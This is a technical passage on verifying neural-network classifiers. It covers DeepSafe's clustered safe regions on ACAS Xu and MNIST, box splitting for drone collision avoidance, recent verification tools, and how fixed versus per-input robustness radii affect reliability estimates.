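*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses the labelled examples to set both the location and the size of each region. The method has five steps.

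1. Collect all examples with known labels and group them with k-means, an algorithm that places $k$ centres, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing. At the start, $k$ is the number of labels.
2. If a group contains several labels, run k-means again inside it, with $k$ equal to the number of labels it contains. Continue until every group has only one label.
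3. For each group, record the centre $c$ and the average distance $r$ of its members from the centre. The largest distance would reach the edge of the group, where examples are sparse and the correct label may change.
4. Rank the groups by density, which is the number of examples divided by $r$, and keep the densest.
5. For a group with label $l$, take each other label $l'$ in turn and ask a verification tool whether any input $x$ satisfies

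$$\|x - c\| \le r \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(x, l') \ge \text{score}(x, l).$$

If no such input exists for any $l'$, the network gives the label $l$ throughout the region. If the tool finds one, an expert has to judge the counterexample. The tool first tries the label with the second-highest score at the centre, because that label is the most likely to yield a counterexample, and finding one takes less time than proving that none exists.

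Checking one label at a time also gives useful partial results. For example, a proof could show that a network that classifies traffic lights never labels a green light as red within the region, even if it sometimes labels one as yellow.

Gopinath and colleagues assume that every input within $r$ of the centre has the group's label. This assumption serves the same purpose as the r-stable ground truth, but the radius is calculated from nearby examples, regardless of how close the other classes are. Suppose red examples lie on a line at −3, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and blue ones at 1.3 and 3.3. The red centre is 0 and the blue centre is 2.3, so k-means keeps the two groups unchanged. The average distance of the red examples from their centre is 1.5, so the red region runs from −1.5 to 1.5 and contains the blue example at 1.3. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that regions with different labels can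 overlap, and they expect the reduced radius to help.

The ACAS Xu examples were grouped by Euclidean distance, which the verification tool, Reluplex, could not handle. The proofs were therefore run on the L1 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the Euclidean ball. The paper prints the inequality between the two distances the wrong way round, but this does not affect the containment. In five dimensions the L1 ball has only 5% of the Euclidean ball's volume. If a group's examples filled a Euclidean ball evenly, their average distance from the centre, which is used as the radius, would be five sixths of the largest distance, and the L1 ball would hold about 2% of the examples.

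### Regions, proofs and counterexamples

| | ACAS Xu, one network | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per example | 5 | 784 |
| Labelled examples | 2,662,704 | 60,000 |
| Groups with several examples | 7,100 | 4,524 |
| Groups with one example | 146 | 3,029 |
| Groups that the tool checked | 40 | 10 |
| Regions proved safe for every label | 18 | 0 |

On ACAS Xu, the tool proved nine more regions safe for some labels but ran out of time on the other labels. It reached no result for three regions and found counterexamples in six. That makes 36 of the 40 regions, and the paper does not account for the other four. The only timing information it gives is the limit of 12 hours per region, which allows up to 20 days for all 40.

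The developers of ACAS Xu rejected some counterexamples because the heading angle and both speeds did not match those of nearby, correctly labelled inputs. When Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search with those three values fixed, two of the six regions had no counterexample left. The developers confirmed the counterexamples in the other four as real errors but considered them minor cases near a border.

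The MNIST results were much worse. The tool checked ten regions against nine wrong labels each and found a counterexample in 88 of the 90 checks. Two fifths of the groups contained a single image, so their average distance from the centre was 0 and they had no region.

Even on ACAS Xu, the 40 regions make up about half a per cent of the groups. Ranking groups by examples per unit of distance also favours large ones. A group of 20,000 examples with a radius of 1 ranks above a group of 1,000 with a radius of 0.1, although the smaller group is 5,000 times as dense by volume in five dimensions. An assessor would want the regions with the highest probability in use, and neither measure of density guarantees that.

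*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives DeepSafe as an example of formal verification. Finding every safe region of a network exactly is far harder. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) note that this problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, and they approximate the regions instead.

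### Splitting a box only where the proof fails

An assessor learns little from a failed proof for a DeepSafe region, because the counterexample may occupy only a tiny corner of it. Irfan, Julian and colleagues divide such regions further in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained their own networks on an early version of the table for ACAS sXu, a variant for small drones, using more than 810,000 training examples for each network.

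Irfan and colleagues first grouped neighbouring examples with the same advisory and then packed each group into boxes. A box grows to include another example only if the enlarged box contains no example from outside the group. This produced an average of 75,801 boxes per network, roughly one for every eleven examples. The boxes end at their outermost examples, so the strip between two differently labelled neighbours belongs to no box. They intended this, since the advisory has to change somewhere in the strip, but the procedure also leaves out some space between boxes with the same label.

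The verification tool Marabou then checks each box. If it finds a wrong advisory, the program cuts the box into four by halving its two widest sides and checks each part. The program stops when every side is down to 5% of that input's full range, and counts whatever is still unproved as unsafe. A uniform grid with cells of that size would have $20^5$, or 3.2 million, cells per network, 42 times the number of boxes before splitting.

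Irfan and colleagues tested a random sample of 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from 45 networks. Marabou settled 36,277 of them within 20 minutes each on four processor threads, with a median time of 3 seconds and a mean of 14. Another 95 needed eight threads and a limit of two hours, and the last three finished within 45 minutes on 96 threads. At 14 seconds per box, checking all of one network's boxes in sequence would take about 12 days.

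The proofs covered 99.66% of the boxes' volume for the median network, 97.68% on average, and 67.03% for the worst network. An assessor could count the unproved volume as error, as in the two-dimensional example. If inputs fell evenly over the boxes, the upper limit on the median network's pmi would be 0.0034. That is above the $10^{-3}$ that Siemens suggested, even before adding anything for the space between boxes.

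This way of using partial proofs depends on ACAS Xu having only five inputs. A proof that reaches 99% of a cell's radius covers 95% of its volume in five dimensions, but almost none of it in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Halving a box along every axis gives 32 parts for ACAS Xu and about $10^{925}$ for CIFAR-10.

### Cells that need no correct label

Irfan and colleagues also checked whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice could collide, using a grid over the other aircraft's position and heading. For each cell, they used the tool ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give anywhere inside it. They then followed all those advisories forward in time, second by second, and recorded which cells the aircraft could reach.

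A cell on a boundary needs no single correct label, because the analysis follows both advisories. Larger cells give less precise results. With 6.86 million cells, the analysis could not rule out a collision, because it had to include movements that no real aircraft would make. With 34.6 million cells, it proved that no collision could occur, and the average time per network rose only from about three hours to four. Both grids used smaller cells near the collision zone and in the areas leading to it.

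The proof covers one pair of speeds, an intruder that never turns, and an aircraft that turns exactly as advised. When turn rates could vary by 0.2 degrees per second, Irfan and colleagues could no longer prove safety with the fine grid. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion to the proof, but about different, older ACAS Xu networks. Its method cuts a set of aircraft states into eight parts when only some of the points checked in it have the expected output.

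### What the tools can prove now

Proofs for networks of this size have become much faster since DeepSafe. A standard collection contains 186 ACAS Xu problems, each of which is to determine whether an expert-written rule holds in a given part of the input space. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the first attempts took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds per problem. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists the rule as holding in 139 of the 186 problems and failing in the other 47.

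A reliability estimate depends on the share of wrong answers in a cell, and newer tools can compute guaranteed bounds on it. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of each advisory when the input varies at random. On 125 ACAS Xu problems, in which two of the five inputs varied by up to 5% of their range, its method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool on better hardware.

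Plain branch and bound still fails on harder cases. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), it ran out of time on every ACAS Xu test of one safety rule. The paper's own method produced bounds, but it ignored regions smaller than $10^{-5}$, which left some uncertainty. How to choose the next split is also an open question, and *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a program to make that choice on the same networks.

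### Robustness regions that follow the distribution

DeepSafe's radius is a rule of thumb. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, worked out how large a region around each input can be in principle. They start with a drawing of two blue clusters, one close to a red cluster and one far from it. With a large radius, the regions around the close clusters intersect, and no classifier can be both accurate and robust there. A small radius avoids this but makes the regions around the distant cluster smaller than they need to be.

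They define a separate region for every input. For two classes, and any measure of distance, the region around a blue input $x$ is

$$V_x = \{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x, x') < \mathrm{dist}(x', \text{red})\},$$

the set of points closer to $x$ than to any red input. (Inputs that are equally likely to be either colour count as red here, and get no region of their own.) Now give every point the label of the nearest possible input, which is essentially the nearest-class rule from the theorem of Yang's group. Any point in $V_x$ is closer to $x$ than to all red inputs, so the nearest input must be blue.

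Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this classifier keeps its label throughout these regions and is as accurate as the best possible classifier. They also prove that no other set of regions can be larger around every input at the same accuracy, so a classifier can gain robustness in one place only by giving some up in another.

The regions $V_x$ have irregular shapes, but each contains a ball of radius $d(x)/2$ around $x$, where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest differently labelled input. Two such balls with different labels cannot overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the centres. The single-radius rule $\varepsilon < r$ is the special case in which every ball must be as small as the smallest one.

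Suppose a line from 0 to 1 has red examples at 0.1 and 0.9 and a blue one at 0.2. A single radius can be at most 0.05, so the three balls cover at most 30% of the line. With separate radii, the red example at 0.9 can have a radius of 0.35, which raises the coverage to 65%.

These results concern the true distribution, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri state that nobody can compute the regions in practice. They prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the ideal classifier as data accumulate, provided that the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. Classifiers that divide the space into cells and take a vote among the examples in each cell do not approach it. They have the empty-cell problem of Zhao and colleagues, in which some cells never receive an example, however much data arrives, and so never get a meaningful label.

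### CIFAR-10 with the average distance

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured show how much room a single radius gives up. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the nearest differently labelled image is 0.479 away on average, and the closest pair is 0.212 apart. Half of each distance gives a radius of 0.240 for a typical image and 0.106 for every image under a single radius. The closest pair therefore shrinks a typical cell by a factor of $0.479/0.212 = 2.26$ along each axis. Over 3,072 axes, that is a factor of

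$$2.26^{3072} \approx 10^{1087}$$

in volume. The same calculation for two other datasets gives:

| | Smallest distance | Average distance | Ratio per axis | Ratio in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.990 | 1.34 | $10^{100}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.479 | 2.26 | $10^{1087}$ |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.264 | 2.81 | $10^{1378}$ |

An assessor cannot use the average distance for every cell, because many images are closer than that to another class. Even if this were possible, a CIFAR-10 grid with sides of 0.479 would need three intervals per pixel value, or about $10^{1466}$ cells. That is $10^{681}$ times fewer than before, but still too many to check.

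Larger balls would not contain many more new photographs either. A typical test image is nearly 0.475 from its nearest training image, so it would be outside every ball at a radius of either 0.106 or 0.24.

A larger radius also makes the assumption of one correct label less plausible. On MNIST the average distance gives a radius of 0.495, and the ball of that radius around a digit contains almost uniformly grey images. Even at 0.4, redrawing digits by hand changed most of their labels. The distance to the nearest labelled example of another class is only an upper limit on the radius, and a loose one when few examples are nearby.

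### What varying radii cost

Varying radii complicate the sum over cells, which requires cells that fill the input space without overlapping. Balls of different sizes can overlap when they have the same label, and they leave gaps. Suppose that region A receives 30% of inputs and region B 25%, and that 10% fall in both. All the errors are in the shared part, where the classifier mislabels one input in five, or 2% of all inputs. The unastuteness is 0.067 in A and 0.08 in B, so the sum is

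$$0.30 \times 0.067 + 0.25 \times 0.08 = 0.04,$$

twice the true figure. The two regions together cover 45% of inputs, not 55%. If the assessor counts the remaining 55% as errors, the estimate becomes useless, and if the assessor ignores it, the estimate describes only part of the job.

Assigning each input to the nearest centre would remove the double counting but give the regions awkward shapes. Splitting the boxes of a grid avoids double counting without this drawback. When a box is cut into four, the parts fill it without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to that of the original. An assessor could therefore start from a coarse grid and split only the boxes that contain two classes or where a proof fails, without changing the formula.

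Each radius also rests on less evidence than the overall minimum. The CIFAR-10 minimum comes from 1.1 billion pairs of images, but the radius around one photograph depends on its distances to 45,000 others, so a rare lookalike from another class is more likely to be missing. As with the overall minimum, new data can only reduce the measured distance, so most of the radii are probably too large. The amount of data per region also varies widely between datasets. DeepSafe's groups averaged 367 examples for ACAS Xu but only eight for MNIST.

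Wrong labels can do less damage when each image has its own radius. The duplicated SVHN photograph with two labels reduces a single shared radius to 0 for all 73,257 training images. With separate radii, the two copies lose their regions and most other images keep theirs. A wrong label can still shrink a few nearby regions. If a picture of a 5 is labelled 1 and lies among five correctly labelled 5s, all six regions shrink.

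Other wrong labels do more damage when each image has its own radius than when all images share one. Most of them don't change the minimum distance between classes that sets a shared radius, but with separate radii a mislabelled image gets a region with the wrong label, which can be large. If the wrong label makes a nearby image of another class appear to be in the same class, the region around the correctly labelled image is also too large.
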